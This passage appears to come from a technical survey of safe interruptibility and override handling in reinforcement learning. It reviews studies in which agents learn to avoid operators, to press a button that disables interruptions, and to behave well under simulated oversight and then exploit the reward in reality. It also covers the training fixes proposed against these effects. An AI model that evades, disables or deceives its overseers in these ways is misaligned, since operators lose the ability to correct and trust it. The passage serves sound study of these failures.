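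They score safe interruptibility only on episodes without an interruption, and they note that this score can be misleading if the agent knows beforehand whether an interruption is coming. Such an agent could behave perfectly in the episodes that count and differently in the rest.

A designer can also keep information about endings from the agent. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents from people's comparisons of pairs of short video clips, without showing the agents the task's real reward. The researchers found that the endings still revealed information about the task. In many simulated robot tasks, for example, the episode ends when the robot falls over, so an agent can learn from the endings alone that falling is bad.

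Christiano and colleagues wanted the agents to learn only from the human comparisons, so they removed the information that the end of an episode provides. In the robot tasks, they let the episode continue after a fall and replaced the ending with a penalty, which the agent had to learn about. In Atari games, they still reset the game after a loss but withheld the signals for a lost life and a finished episode, so the agent received continuous play. This gives the agent no explicit ending to attribute to anyone, although a reset changes the picture on the screen and may still reveal that something happened.

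### Learning what makes a passenger stop the car

The learner built by Tennenholtz and colleagues goes further than any of these designs in estimating the hazard of a human stop from experience. It is told from the start that the chance of a stop follows a logistic curve in the running total of hidden costs. It isn't given the cost of each action or the constant b that sets the passenger's patience.

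An uneventful step is evidence that costs are low, because such a step is less likely if they are high. Suppose b = 4 and the learner is comparing the hypothesis that a sudden lane change costs nothing with the hypothesis that it costs 4. After one such change, the hazard is about 2% per step under the first hypothesis and 50% under the second. The probability that the car survives the next three steps is therefore about 0.95 under the first and 0.125 under the second. Three uneventful steps multiply the odds in favor of the first hypothesis by more than seven.

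The learner applies this reasoning to every step of every run. It looks for the costs that maximize

$$\sum_{\text{steps survived}} \log(1 - \rho) \;+ \sum_{\text{steps with a stop}} \log \rho$$

where ρ is the hazard that those costs imply at each step, minus a term that discourages large costs. Because each step adds information, Tennenholtz and colleagues can bound the error for each state and action separately. With high probability, and leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the error is at most

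$$|\hat{c} - c| \lesssim \sqrt{\frac{\kappa\, S A H L^3}{n}}$$

Here n is the number of earlier visits to that state and action at that time step, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, H is the maximum length of an episode, and L limits the overall size of the costs. The bound halves when n quadruples.

The factor κ is the reciprocal of the logistic curve's smallest slope anywhere in the task, so it is larger when the curve gets flatter. If every hazard were close to 50%, κ would be about 4, but a hazard of 2% somewhere raises it to at least 51, which makes the bound more than three times as wide. Where the curve is flat, an extra unit of cost barely changes the chance of a stop, so the learner has trouble detecting that cost. A well-behaved car with a patient passenger is therefore a difficult case. Tennenholtz and colleagues leave open whether an agent needs accurate costs in every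 state to act well.

They also prove that when an agent uses these estimates, its total shortfall from the best policy grows with the square root of the number of episodes, so its average shortfall per episode shrinks towards zero.

For larger tasks, neural networks replace the exact calculation. The learner cuts each run into overlapping windows of recent behaviour and labels a window positive if a stop came at its end and negative otherwise. It trains three networks to estimate a cost for each step, using the sum of these costs to predict the window's label. The policy receives the lowest of the three estimates at each step, added up over the window, which encourages it to try behaviour whose cost is still uncertain. The learner also replaces the fixed discount factor with the estimated chance that the run continues past each step, so rewards beyond a likely stop count for less.

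The main test is a driving game called Backseat Driver, in which a car on an endless five-lane road earns reward for overtaking. In one version, each coin the car picks up adds 1 to a hidden cost. With b = 6 and a memory of 30 decisions, the hazard (the chance of being stopped at each decision) is about 0.25% if the car has collected no coins in the last 30 decisions and 50% if it has collected six. The car can see the coins, but it can learn that they raise the hazard only from being stopped.

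The other version uses human judgements. Tennenholtz and colleagues recorded more than 5,000 runs by agents ranging from random to expert. They played some of them back to five human supervisors, who were asked to stop the car whenever it drove uncomfortably. Many supervisors stopped it for switching lanes back and forth for no apparent reason. This produced 512 examples of stops. The researchers trained a model to predict the stops and built it into the game, so the model, rather than a person, stopped the agents in the experiment.

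They compared their method with a standard policy-gradient algorithm, which adjusts the policy directly from the rewards, and with two extensions of it. The scores are averages over five training runs, with standard deviations, and leave out any penalties used in training:

| Agent | Coins | Model of human stops |
|---|---|---|
| Standard algorithm | 5.3 ± 0.8 | 4.9 ± 1.5 |
| Standard, with memory of the run | 3.4 ± 0.2 | 5.0 ± 1.8 |
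| Standard, with a fixed penalty for each stop | 5.9 ± 1.4 | 7.4 ± 1.7 |
| Learned costs | 8.7 ± 1.4 | 8.3 ± 1.3 |
| Learned costs, with a fixed penalty for each stop | 8.4 ± 1.3 | 7.7 ± 0.3 |
| Learned costs, with a penalty for estimated cost | 6.0 ± 0.8 | 11.8 ± 1.5 |

The history of the agent with memory contains everything it needs to act optimally, yet it did worse than the memoryless agent on coins and about the same on human stops. Having that information was evidently not enough, and the explicit model of how stops arise made a large difference. On human stops, though, the plain version of the method did only slightly better than a fixed penalty, and the gap was smaller than the spread between training runs.

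The method also beat the baselines on hidden-cost versions of four small arcade games, most clearly in Breakout, where it scored 8.2 and the best baseline scored 1.4. In the driving game, replacing the survival estimate with a fixed discount factor reduced the method's scores to 6.9 on coins and 5.9 on human stops. Using a window half or twice the correct length made little difference overall. This suggests the method still works when the learner is somewhat wrong about how long passengers remember, but it doesn't test stops that follow a completely different rule.

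In the driving game, unlike in the theory, hitting another car also ends the episode early. The arcade games have natural endings too, such as missing the ball in Breakout. In the appendix, the researchers say they labelled runs "according to whether they ended in termination", but they don't say whether a crash counted as a termination.

This detail determines what the experiments show about telling the causes apart. If crashes counted as terminations, the networks learned a single hazard for stops and crashes, and treated dangerous driving as something the passenger disliked. That could still produce a good driver, since the car should avoid both. If crashes didn't count, the learner had a cause label for every ending, so it never had to infer who was responsible. Either way, the results show that a learner given the form of the rule can estimate which behaviour leads to a stop, but not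 that it can separate stops from crashes by itself.

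## What an agent learns when overrides are recorded as ordinary endings

If a learner treats an operator's stop like any other ending, it will usually train the agent to avoid being stopped. The argument for this has three premises and a conclusion:

- Once an episode ends, the agent earns nothing more.
- The agent can expect positive reward if it carries on.
- Some of its actions make an override more likely than others.
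- Training therefore favours the actions that make an override less likely.

To see how strong this pressure is, let V be the reward the agent can expect if the episode continues past the next step, and let h(a) be the override hazard after action a. If the learner records overrides as terminations, the value of action a is

$$Q(a) = r(a) + \gamma\,(1 - h(a))\,V$$

where r(a) is the immediate reward. Now compare a cautious action a with a risky action b that would otherwise lead to an equally good future:

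$$Q(a) - Q(b) = [\,r(a) - r(b)\,] + \gamma V\,[\,h(b) - h(a)\,]$$

The second term is the pressure to avoid overrides. It grows with the reward still to come and with how much the agent's choice changes the hazard.

Suppose the delivery robot is ten steps from the door, and an operator stops it one time in ten on the direct route. The direct route is then worth 0.81 instead of 0.90. Each extra step multiplies the value by only 0.99, so the robot gains from any detour that avoids the operator and adds up to ten steps. The learner computes the same numbers whether the operator was preventing collisions, in which case the detour may be sensible, or stopping robots for maintenance, in which case it wastes time.

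### Testing the premises

The first premise is the standard convention that an agent finishing an episode enters an absorbing state, which it never leaves and where its reward is always zero. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, point out that many imitation-learning algorithms assume this zero reward without stating it. In these algorithms, a classifier scores each of the agent's steps by how much it resembles an expert's, and the score serves as the reward. One common version of the score is always positive, so every extra step adds reward, and any ending, even a successful one, makes the agent miss out on more.

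In their example, an expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. An imitator can step back from state 2 once and collect the reward for the expert's first move twice. With γ at 0.99, stepping back increases the imitator's discounted return unless the reward for the first move is less than about 2% of the reward for the last. With a fully trained classifier, it would be about 63%. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, consider an idealized classifier that assigns equal rewards to expert moves and none to other moves. They calculate that looping forever then gives a higher return than finishing whenever γ is above about 0.62. Most training uses a much higher γ.

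Kostrikov and colleagues replace the zero with a learned reward for the absorbing state, but they describe that state to the learner in the same way however the episode ended. Jena and colleagues tested their own version of the method in small grid worlds where an episode can end in success or in failure, such as touching lava. It settled on poor policies, which they attribute to its inability to tell the endings apart. This suggests that a better estimate of an ending's value is not enough if all endings must share that estimate.

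The second premise fails when the agent expects negative reward from carrying on. V is then negative, so a higher hazard raises the value of an action and the pressure reverses. Leike and colleagues note that an agent that gets zero for being shut down can gain by either preventing or causing the shutdown, unless its expected future reward is exactly zero.

Suppose the delivery robot loses one point per step and gets 50 points for the delivery. Without discounting, its expected return is −20 when it is 70 steps from the door, so an immediate stop, worth zero, is an improvement. At 40 steps, its expected return is +10, so it should avoid being stopped. The robot would therefore have a reason to provoke the operator into stopping it early in the trip and to evade the operator later.

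Jena and colleagues observed this reversal with ordinary endings. They used an always-negative version of the classifier's score, which gives the agent a reason to finish quickly. In one of their worlds, the task is to open a red door and then a blue one, but opening the blue door ends the episode even if the red door is still closed. In worlds with such shortcuts, agents trained on negative scores settled on poor policies. In simpler worlds, where reaching the goal was the only way to end the episode, the agent learned the task even when the researchers fixed the classifier's output at 0.5, so that the score contained no information about the expert.

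When some actions lead to recorded terminations, adding the same constant to every reward can turn an agent that seeks stops into one that avoids them. A designer may regard this constant as a minor detail, and in a task that never ends, it doesn't change how policies rank.

The third premise requires the agent's actions to affect its chance of being stopped. If power cuts halt all robots at random, h(a) is the same for every action and the avoidance term is zero, though the cuts still make the agent less patient, as in the earlier example with a reduced discount factor. The agent must also have tried actions with different hazards during training, because training can't reinforce behaviour that never occurred.

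### The robot that stays indoors

Orseau and Armstrong illustrate the argument with a warehouse robot that can either stay inside and sort boxes, for a reward of 0.6, or go outside and carry boxes in, for a reward of 1 because that job is more important. It rains half the time. If it rains while the robot is outside, a person shuts it down and carries it inside, and the robot gets no reward. Going outside therefore gives an average reward of 0.5, so the robot learns to stay inside and sort.

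(These figures work as payments per job. Orseau and Armstrong's diagram also gives zero for the step of going outside, and on a count of reward per step, sorting would win even in dry weather.)

The robot changes jobs only if shutdowns are common enough. If it is shut down with probability p when it goes outside, its expected reward for going out is 1 − p, so it stays indoors once p exceeds 40%. At 30%, the shutdowns would lower its estimate of the outdoor job's value but leave its choice unchanged. An operator who watched only the robot's behaviour would see no effect until the shutdown rate passed 40%.

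Whether the robot has made a mistake depends on what happens after training. If somebody will always bring it in from the rain, sorting earns more reward, and the robot has found the best policy for its circumstances. Orseau and Armstrong object that the interventions have changed the task. The designer wanted a robot that carries boxes and didn't consider the shutdowns part of that task, but the robot learned as if they were.

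The robot in this example doesn't need a concept of a person, a button or a shutdown. It only needs to average the returns that follow each choice. If a trapdoor outside swallowed half of the robots that went out, the learner would arrive at the same 0.5 and the robot would stay in. Withholding the cause label therefore doesn't remove the pressure to avoid overrides, even when the agent can't tell an override from an accident.

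### A car trained on takeovers

An early experiment with a real car met the conditions of the argument. In *Learning to Drive in a Day*, Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018) taught a small electric car to follow a lane using a single camera. The reward was forward speed, and the episode ended when the safety driver took control. The car had no other information about what good driving was. Because the learning rule counted no reward after an ending, a takeover removed all the reward the car could have received by driving on.

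On a 250-metre stretch of private road, driving straight at constant speed led to 11 takeovers, and random actions led to 34. The best policy trained directly on camera images needed one takeover after 37 minutes and 35 episodes of training. When a second network compressed the images first, the best policy drove the whole stretch without a takeover after 15 minutes and 11 episodes.

Here the pressure to avoid takeovers produced the intended behaviour. The driver took over when the car left its lane and couldn't recover, so staying in the lane was the obvious way to avoid a takeover. The discount factor was also only 0.9, so the car in effect planned about ten steps ahead and had little reason to avoid later takeovers. Kendall and colleagues nevertheless warn that an agent trained this way may avoid difficult manoeuvres, such as turning right in the UK, where a right turn crosses oncoming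 traffic. Avoiding them would reduce takeovers but make the car less useful.

The researchers also had to separate causes by hand. The driver sometimes ended an episode for reasons unrelated to the car's driving, often because someone else wanted to use the road. For these cases, they built an "undo" command that discarded the episode and restored the model to its earlier state. In effect, the driver labelled whether the car's driving had caused the ending, and the learner was not trained on the episodes that would have misled it.

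### What attribution would add

Training makes an agent avoid the situations in which it has been stopped, even if it can't tell what stopped it. An agent that can tell what stopped it can also act on that cause.

Suppose the warehouse robot can see the weather before it leaves. It can carry boxes on dry days and sort on wet ones, for an average reward of 0.8, and nobody would object. Suppose instead that it can't see the rain but can see whether the operator is on duty, which is half the time regardless of the weather. It can then carry boxes when the operator is away and sort when the operator is there, also for an average of 0.8. Because the rewards are equal, the learner has no reason to prefer the harmless policy to the one that evades supervision. A robot that can see both the weather and the operator can get a higher average, 0.9, by carrying boxes in dry weather and also in the rain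 when the operator is away.

Leike and colleagues' agents did much the same in the test world with the visible supervisor.

An agent that can't tell an override from an ordinary ending can learn to disable the override as well as to avoid it. In the test world with the interrupting cell, Leike and colleagues also placed a button that disables the interruption but requires a longer path. An interrupted agent ends up with about −100 points, while one that gets through keeps most of the 50 for reaching the goal, so pressing the button is worth roughly 70 points on average. Of their two algorithms, A2C learned to press it, while Rainbow ignored interruptions because of how it learns. A2C could learn this without representing the button as an off-switch, because episodes in which it stepped on that cell went better.

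A2C found the button by trial and error in a world where it could press the button many times. An agent that attributes stops to people could also generalize to new settings. A robot whose model includes people at consoles causing stops could apply that model in a new building on the first day, and might avoid the operator in a way it had never tried, whereas a robot that has only learned that one corridor yields low reward knows nothing about the new building. This prediction is based on how planning works, and none of the experiments described here tested it.

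The closest real system is a delivery-style robot that drives on pavements. In *LaND*, Kahn, Abbeel and Levine (2020) recorded whether the robot's autonomy was on or off at each point, which amounts to labelling human overrides. A person following with a remote control disengaged the robot when it hit something or drove into the street or a driveway, or was about to. They trained a network to predict the probability of disengagement at each future step from the current camera image and a planned sequence of steering commands. The robot then chose the sequence whose predicted probabilities had the lowest total.

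The training data covered 17.4 km of pavement and contained 1,926 disengagements. On 2.3 km of pavement it had never seen, the robot averaged 87.5 metres between disengagements. A policy trained to imitate successful driving averaged 13.4 metres, and a re-implementation of Kendall and colleagues' method averaged 2.0. The last result is weak evidence about the value of a cause label, because Kahn and colleagues gave that method the same label in the form of a penalty for each disengagement. They also acknowledge that they couldn't replicate the earlier methods perfectly.

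In these tests the robot's only objective was to avoid disengagements, since the routes had no junctions and the researchers switched off the term for heading towards a goal. The robot stayed on the pavement because it controlled only its steering and had few other ways to avoid disengagements. It couldn't stand still, outrun the person with the remote control or interfere with the signal. With a wider choice of actions, the same planner would select any of these behaviours that its model associated with fewer disengagements.

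### Avoiding stops without doing the task

In *RLIF*, Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) use interventions as the entire reward. The learner gets −1 for the step just before a person or simulated expert intervenes and 0 for every other step. The expert may take over for a few steps and then hands control back, so these are interruptions rather than final stops. They reason that people often find it easier to spot a mistake than to correct it well. A safety driver who brakes hard just before a collision has identified a situation the car should have avoided, without showing it how to drive.

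The method works if the timing of the interventions is informative. In a simulated walking task, the expert who took over reached only about 20% of the reference score. The agent reached 103% when interventions came mostly after it chose a worse action than the expert would have, but only 19% when they came at random. Random interventions don't depend on what the agent does, so the third premise of the argument fails and the agent learns nothing from trying to avoid them.

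The method also worked with a human operator and a real robot arm. The arm learned to insert a peg into a tight hole with a 100% success rate after six rounds of training, about 20 minutes in total, and to unfold a cloth with a 95% success rate after seven rounds. The arm evidently had no easier way to avoid interventions than to complete these tasks.

Pronovost and colleagues studied what happens when there is an easier way, using a simulated lunar lander, a two-legged walker and a runner called Half Cheetah. In most experiments, the supervisor with the emergency stop was a policy already trained to do the task well. It stopped the agent whenever the agent's action was worse than the best one by more than a threshold B. The lower the threshold, the smaller the mistake that brings a stop.

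Pronovost and colleagues explain this in terms of the set of policies that the supervisor would never stop. If the supervisor stops every departure from the ideal action, this set contains only the ideal policy, and avoiding stops is the same as doing the task. If the supervisor stops only one dangerous action, the set is large and includes many useless policies. They prove that, within this set, RLIF does not favour policies that do the task. The version they analyse selects the policy with the most varied actions, as if the task reward were zero everywhere.

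A separate experiment with the lander shows this. The supervisor stopped the lander when it descended too fast near the ground, which a competent pilot never does. An agent could avoid these stops by landing gently or by staying away from the ground. The agents trained with RLIF learned to stay away from the ground, which gave the supervisor no reason to stop them, but they never landed.

Pronovost and colleagues propose Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning (RIFT), which starts from a prior policy, typically one trained to imitate demonstrations. The learner receives −1 for each stop, plus a penalty for moving away from the prior policy. It is therefore trained to avoid stops while staying as close as possible to a policy that already contains some information about the task. Under the same supervisor, the lander trained with RIFT learned to land. When the researchers made the supervisor strict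 enough to stop even the expert, the lander learned to descend more slowly than the expert and sometimes circled back for a second attempt.

They also delayed the stops, as a human reaction would. The table shows the share of successful runs when nobody was supervising, with 95% confidence intervals. The stops carried a penalty of −1 in both methods:

| Delay in steps | RLIF | RIFT |
|---|---|---|
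| 0 | 0.62 ± 0.16 | 0.99 ± 0.00 |
| 8 | 0.27 ± 0.25 | 1.00 ± 0.00 |
| 20 | 0.35 ± 0.27 | 0.99 ± 0.00 |
| 32 | 0.01 ± 0.02 | 0.99 ± 0.00 |
| 64 | 0.02 ± 0.03 | 0.99 ± 0.01 |

A delayed stop penalizes whatever the agent is doing when the stop arrives, which makes it harder for the agent to identify the action that provoked the stop. RLIF learns only from this penalty. Its results varied too much between runs to show a smooth decline over the shorter delays, but it almost never succeeded with delays of 32 steps or more.

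RIFT's advantage comes from the prior policy rather than from interpreting stops better. To check this, Pronovost and colleagues trained a prior policy on the stops alone. It succeeded in nearly half of its runs, and RIFT hardly improved it. They also prove that no rule for choosing among the policies that are never stopped is right for every task. A record of stops often doesn't contain enough information about the task, so the rest has to come from another source.

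All the supervisors in this work were simulated, and the researchers list the lack of human subjects as a limitation. They did test two kinds of error. RIFT succeeded 91% of the time with false alarms in 90% of otherwise successful runs, and 95% of the time with 99% of the warranted stops missing. False alarms did more damage because each one also keeps the learner from seeing the rest of the run. Real supervisors differ in ways these tests don't cover, such as growing more trusting as the agent improves.

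### A stop with no penalty

An agent that loses a point for every stop can be expected to avoid stops, so an experiment without that penalty is more informative. Pronovost and colleagues trained the lander with RIFT and set the reward for stops to zero, which gave the learner no explicit reason to change the prior policy. The only effect of the supervisor on the training data was that each stop was recorded as a termination. The policy still shifted to avoid stops, and its success rate collapsed.

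Even with zero reward for stops, the method still scores each step for staying close to the prior policy and for keeping its actions varied. Pronovost and colleagues explain that an agent can't collect these scores after its episode has ended, so losing them acts as a penalty for being stopped. By the argument at the start of this section, the scores were presumably positive on balance. If they had been negative, labelling stops as ordinary endings should have drawn the policy towards being stopped.

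Pronovost and colleagues record the stop as a truncation, so the learner keeps bootstrapping from the state the agent had reached. The value of the future is then the same whether or not the supervisor intervenes, so the hazard no longer multiplies V and the avoidance term in the argument disappears. They also chose truncation because their proofs assume that the task's dynamics stay fixed, and a terminal label in effect changes them.

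This remedy requires the learner's records to include the cause of each ending, or at least to distinguish stops from real terminations such as a crash. The policy doesn't need to observe this information. The remedy removes only the part of the incentive that comes from the ending. The −1 penalty remains, because Pronovost and colleagues want the agent to learn from being stopped, and an agent trained with it will still avoid stops. A designer who wants the agent to neither seek nor avoid stops would also have to remove the penalty and make sure that stops don't bias what the agent learns in some other way.

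## Training methods that keep overrides out of what is learned

The warehouse robot learned to stay indoors because its learning algorithm treated the operator's shutdowns as part of the outdoor environment. Orseau and Armstrong propose treating an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own policy instead. The warehouse and its rewards stay the same, but for a few steps a different rule chooses the robot's actions. In the training records, the robot appears to have chosen to go back inside. Some algorithms can learn from such records without further correction. An earlier proposal would instead have given the agent extra reward to make up for whatever it lost through an interruption.

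### The interruption scheme

Orseau and Armstrong build an interruption from three parts:

- The initiation function I gives the probability, after a given history h, that an interruption should begin. It might be 1 when the operator sends a stop signal or a sensor detects a cliff edge, and 0 otherwise.
- The number θ, between 0 and 1, is the probability that the agent obeys when I calls for an interruption.
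- The interruption policy π_INT chooses the actions in the meantime, such as stepping back from the edge or standing still.

If π is the agent's ordinary policy, which they call the base policy, then the agent's actual behaviour is a mixture:

$$\text{INT}^{\theta}(\pi)(a \mid h) = \theta I(h)\, \pi_{\text{INT}}(a \mid h) + (1 - \theta I(h))\, \pi(a \mid h)$$

If I is 1 and θ is 0.9, the agent follows the interruption policy 90% of the time and its base policy the other 10%. Both numbers are part of the agent's design and determine what it does after someone presses the button, not how often people press it.

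An agent is safely interruptible if, after training with interruptions, it acts as though none will ever happen again. To make this precise, take a history h_t that the interrupted agent has produced up to time t, and suppose that interruptions stop there. Let V*(h_t) be the return from following the best policy for the uninterrupted task, and V^π(h_t) the return from following the agent's base policy. The strong version of the definition requires

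$$\lim_{t \to \infty} \left[\, V^{*}(h_t) - V^{\pi}(h_t) \,\right] = 0$$

for every initiation function and every interruption policy, with θ rising to 1 over time. A weaker version requires only that the average gap shrinks to zero.

MIRI, an AI safety research institute, describes work on safe interruptibility as formalizing one part of corrigibility, the broader property of an agent helping its operators correct it. A safely interruptible agent is indifferent to people changing its actions, but not necessarily to people changing its goals.

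### An agent that dodges interruptions

An agent that earns as much reward as possible while expecting interruptions does not meet this definition. Orseau and Armstrong prove this with an example that has two states and a discount factor of 0.5. In the first state, the agent can earn 0.9 and stay, or earn 1 and move to the second state. In the second state, it can earn 1 at every step, but an interruption there forces it to take an action that earns no reward.

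Without interruptions, moving on is worth 1/(1 − 0.5), or 2. If the agent is interrupted at least half the time in the second state, the first reward is still 1, but the next is worth at most 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. Everything after that adds at most 0.5, so the total is at most 1.75. Staying in the first state forever is worth 0.9/(1 − 0.5), or 1.8, so the agent stays.

An operator watching this agent would see nothing wrong, because the agent never needs interrupting. But if the operator left permanently, the agent would keep earning 1.8 indefinitely when it could earn 2.

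### Why Q-learning passes and Sarsa fails

Q-learning and Sarsa are two classic algorithms that keep a table of values Q(s, a), one for each action in each state. After the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in s′, both algorithms move Q(s, a) towards a target. They differ in how they fill in the future:

$$\text{Q-learning:}\quad r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') \qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa:}\quad r + \gamma\, Q(s', a_{\text{next}})$$

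Here a_next is the action the agent actually takes in s′.

Suppose the agent moves to the second state and an interruption forces it to take the worthless action. Sarsa uses the value of that forced action in its target. Over many interruptions, its estimate for moving on settles at 1.75 or less, while its estimate for staying settles at 1.8, so it learns to stay. Q-learning uses the value of the best action available in the second state, whatever action the agent was forced to take. Its estimate for moving on is therefore 1 + 0.5 × 2, or 2, however often the operator interrupts. The forced step still updates the table, but it changes only the estimate for the worthless action.

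Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible if the agent keeps trying every action in every state. They also prove that Sarsa is not safely interruptible. A small change fixes this. The modified version, Safe Sarsa, computes its target from the value of an action drawn from the base policy instead of the action the agent actually takes next.

Q-learning and Safe Sarsa need neither a cause label nor any other sign that an interruption has happened, but they do need a correct record of the action the agent carried out. If the log instead contains the action the policy proposed, the learner will attribute the consequences of the executed action to the proposed one. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly advises that, when a shield (a program that blocks or replaces unsafe actions) is used, the value estimate should be learned from the executed action.

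θ has to stay below 1 during training because the agent must keep trying every action. If every visit to a state led to an interruption, the agent would never learn what its other actions do there. One schedule that satisfies the theorem sets θ to 1 − c/√n, where n counts the visits to the state and c is a positive constant no larger than 1. With c = 1, the agent ignores one interruption request in ten after 100 visits and one in a hundred after 10,000. A smaller c makes the stop button more reliable but gives the agent fewer chances to explore. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether θ could rise faster. Few operators would accept these failure rates when a forklift is coming, so the proof is better suited to interruptions that are only inconvenient to miss than to emergencies.

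They also prove the weaker version of safe interruptibility for an idealized agent that learns to act well in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. This agent is uncomputable, so nobody could build it, but it is a counterexample to the idea that a sufficiently intelligent reward-seeker must resist being stopped. θ again rises slowly, so after a million steps the agent would still disregard about 7% of interruptions.

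### The off-switch test

In 2017, Leike and colleagues tried out the theory in their test world with the interrupting cell and the button that disables it. Rainbow, a neural-network descendant of Q-learning, ignored the button. A2C, which adjusts its policy directly from the returns it receives, learned to press it. These results matched the theory's prediction, but only after two implementation choices.

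The first was to change Rainbow's code to record the executed action. When an interrupted agent tried to move left, the environment forced it to move up into a wall, and the learner had to store "up". Without this change, Rainbow would have learned that moving left from that cell leaves the agent in place.

The second was to switch off multi-step returns, which add up several actual rewards before bootstrapping. Those rewards can include some earned during an interruption, which brings back Sarsa's problem. Leike and colleagues saw this effect in a related world, where three-step returns quickly changed what the agent learned. Rainbow normally uses multi-step returns, so their result doesn't show that the standard algorithm would leave the button alone.

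They attributed the difference between the two agents to on-policy versus off-policy learning. An on-policy algorithm learns the value of the behaviour that produced its data, while an off-policy algorithm can learn about a different policy. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, showed that this distinction does not separate the two kinds of agent.

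### When something changes the agent's actions

Langlois and Everitt add one function to the usual description of a task. This function, P_A(a | π, s), gives the probability that action a is carried out in state s when the agent's policy is π. It can represent an operator's interruption, a safety constraint or a damaged motor. It can also depend on the whole policy, as when a supervisor inspects the agent's plans before letting it act.

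What matters is whether this function appears in the equation that the algorithm solves. Q-learning looks for values that satisfy

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\!\left[ \max_{a'} Q(s', a') \right]$$

where R(s, a) is the expected reward. P_A appears nowhere in this equation, so the solution is the same whatever happens to the agent's actions. The same holds for Virtual Sarsa, which uses the same repair as Safe Sarsa. Virtual Sarsa is an on-policy algorithm, and yet it ignores interruptions.

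Ordinary Sarsa, which Langlois and Everitt call Empirical Sarsa, averages over the actions that actually follow. It therefore accounts for modifications at later steps, but not for any change to the action it is choosing now. This gives it an incentive to move towards states where its actions will be modified less. Evolution strategies, which try variations of a policy and keep those that score best, account for both kinds of modification and can also favour policies that avoid triggering them.

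An experiment with simulated oversight shows the differences. The agent chooses between doing a task in a simulation and doing it in reality. In the simulation, the reward is 0 for completing the task properly and 1 for exploiting a flaw in the reward. In reality, the rewards for the same choices are 2 and 3. Whenever the agent enters reality, a supervisor first runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor replaces the agent's real action with an abort, which carries a 3-point penalty. 10% of the time, the environment sends the agent to the place it didn't choose, to guarantee exploration.

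Langlois and Everitt also reran the off-switch test. A further test, adapted from Leike and colleagues, puts a bottle of whisky in the agent's path. Drinking it earns a small reward but makes most later actions random, so a sensible agent leaves it alone. The average rewards in the last column follow from the payoffs above:

| Algorithm | Disables off-switch | Drinks whisky | Under simulated oversight | Average reward |
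|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes | Chooses reality and exploits everywhere, so it is caught | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes | Same as Q-learning | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No | Chooses the simulation and exploits there | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No | Chooses reality, behaves in simulation, exploits in reality | 2.7 |

Under simulated oversight, each algorithm settled on a single strategy across all 100 of its training runs. An honest agent, which chose reality and completed the task properly, would score 1.8 on average. The evolution strategy algorithm scored higher by passing an inspection and then misbehaving. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa may be preferable despite their low scores, because they make the flaw in the reward obvious to the supervisor.

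The whisky column shows that an algorithm that doesn't learn from interruptions doesn't learn from damage to itself either. A designer can get the right behaviour in both cases by choosing which action to log. Q-learning ignores the modification if the log contains the executed action. If the log contains the proposed action instead, Q-learning treats the random moves as part of how the environment responds, and learns to avoid the whisky. The training code therefore needs a cause label after all, to show whether a person or a fault changed the action.

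These results offer little direct reassurance about language models, because developers mostly train them with policy-gradient methods such as GRPO, which are closer to A2C than to Q-learning. Orseau and Armstrong did not settle whether such policy-search methods can easily be made safely interruptible.

### What deletion does to a gamble

Orseau and Armstrong warn that discarding every episode that contains an override is likely to introduce a bias. Suppose an agent can choose between a safe reward of 3 and a gamble that yields +10 or −10 with equal chance, which averages 0. An operator interrupts the agent whenever the gamble is going badly, and the learner deletes those episodes. Every gamble left in the data yielded +10, so the learner values the gamble at 10 and the agent prefers it to the safe reward.

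The operator doesn't need to catch every bad outcome. If a fraction q of them gets interrupted and deleted, the gamble appears to be worth

$$\frac{0.5 \times 10 - 0.5\,(1-q) \times 10}{0.5 + 0.5\,(1-q)} = \frac{10q}{2-q}$$

This exceeds 3 once q passes 6/13, or about 46%. Deletion, which was supposed to make the agent neutral about interruptions, then leads it to gamble every time, and the operator has to step in far more often than if the agent had taken the safe reward.

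Language-model training offers a practical comparison, because many developers leave out answers that hit the length limit, as *DAPO* does. Li and colleagues found that the more of these answers they left out, the faster the model's answers grew towards the limit. Leaving out 30% had nearly the same effect on growth as leaving out all of them. Deletion bias would produce this pattern, because removing only the long answers that hit the limit leaves the long answers that finish in the data.

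Whether the bias outweighs the benefit seems to depend on how often answers get cut off, and why. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) reports that filtering helped in the first stage of training, with a limit of about 8,000 tokens, where penalties for cut-off answers added a lot of noise. In the last stage, with a limit of about 32,000, the model did better and wrote more concisely without filtering. In a run described in *What Broke & Why* (2026), so many good answers were too long that filtering removed most of the batch. So few answers were left in each group that their rewards didn't differ, and learning stopped without an error message. Raising the length limit solved the problem.

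The bias can also be hard to see in the usual measurements. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes training that began with about 40% of answers being cut off. Under one form of filtering, accuracy on finished answers kept rising, but that measure excluded the same answers that training did. Similarly, counting only completed gambles would make it look as if the gamble returned 10 every time.

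### When a learner can safely drop flagged steps

Dropping interrupted steps is sometimes the right thing to do. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, by El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, gives one such case, in which several agents learn side by side and one agent's interruptions affect what the others experience.

Their example is two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often takes the controls to brake, which slows both cars down. He doesn't dare to brake when the car behind is very close. The rear car is never interrupted itself, but it learns to tailgate, despite a small penalty, because this keeps Adam from intervening. When snow falls and Adam needs to brake, he can't do it safely.

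With several agents, the best policy for one depends on the others, so El Mhamdi and colleagues replace the original definition of safe interruptibility. They require that every agent can still explore everything despite interruptions, and that, given an agent's current state and action, the update to its values doesn't depend on how often any agent is interrupted. Ordinary Q-learning meets the second requirement if agents can observe everyone's executed actions.

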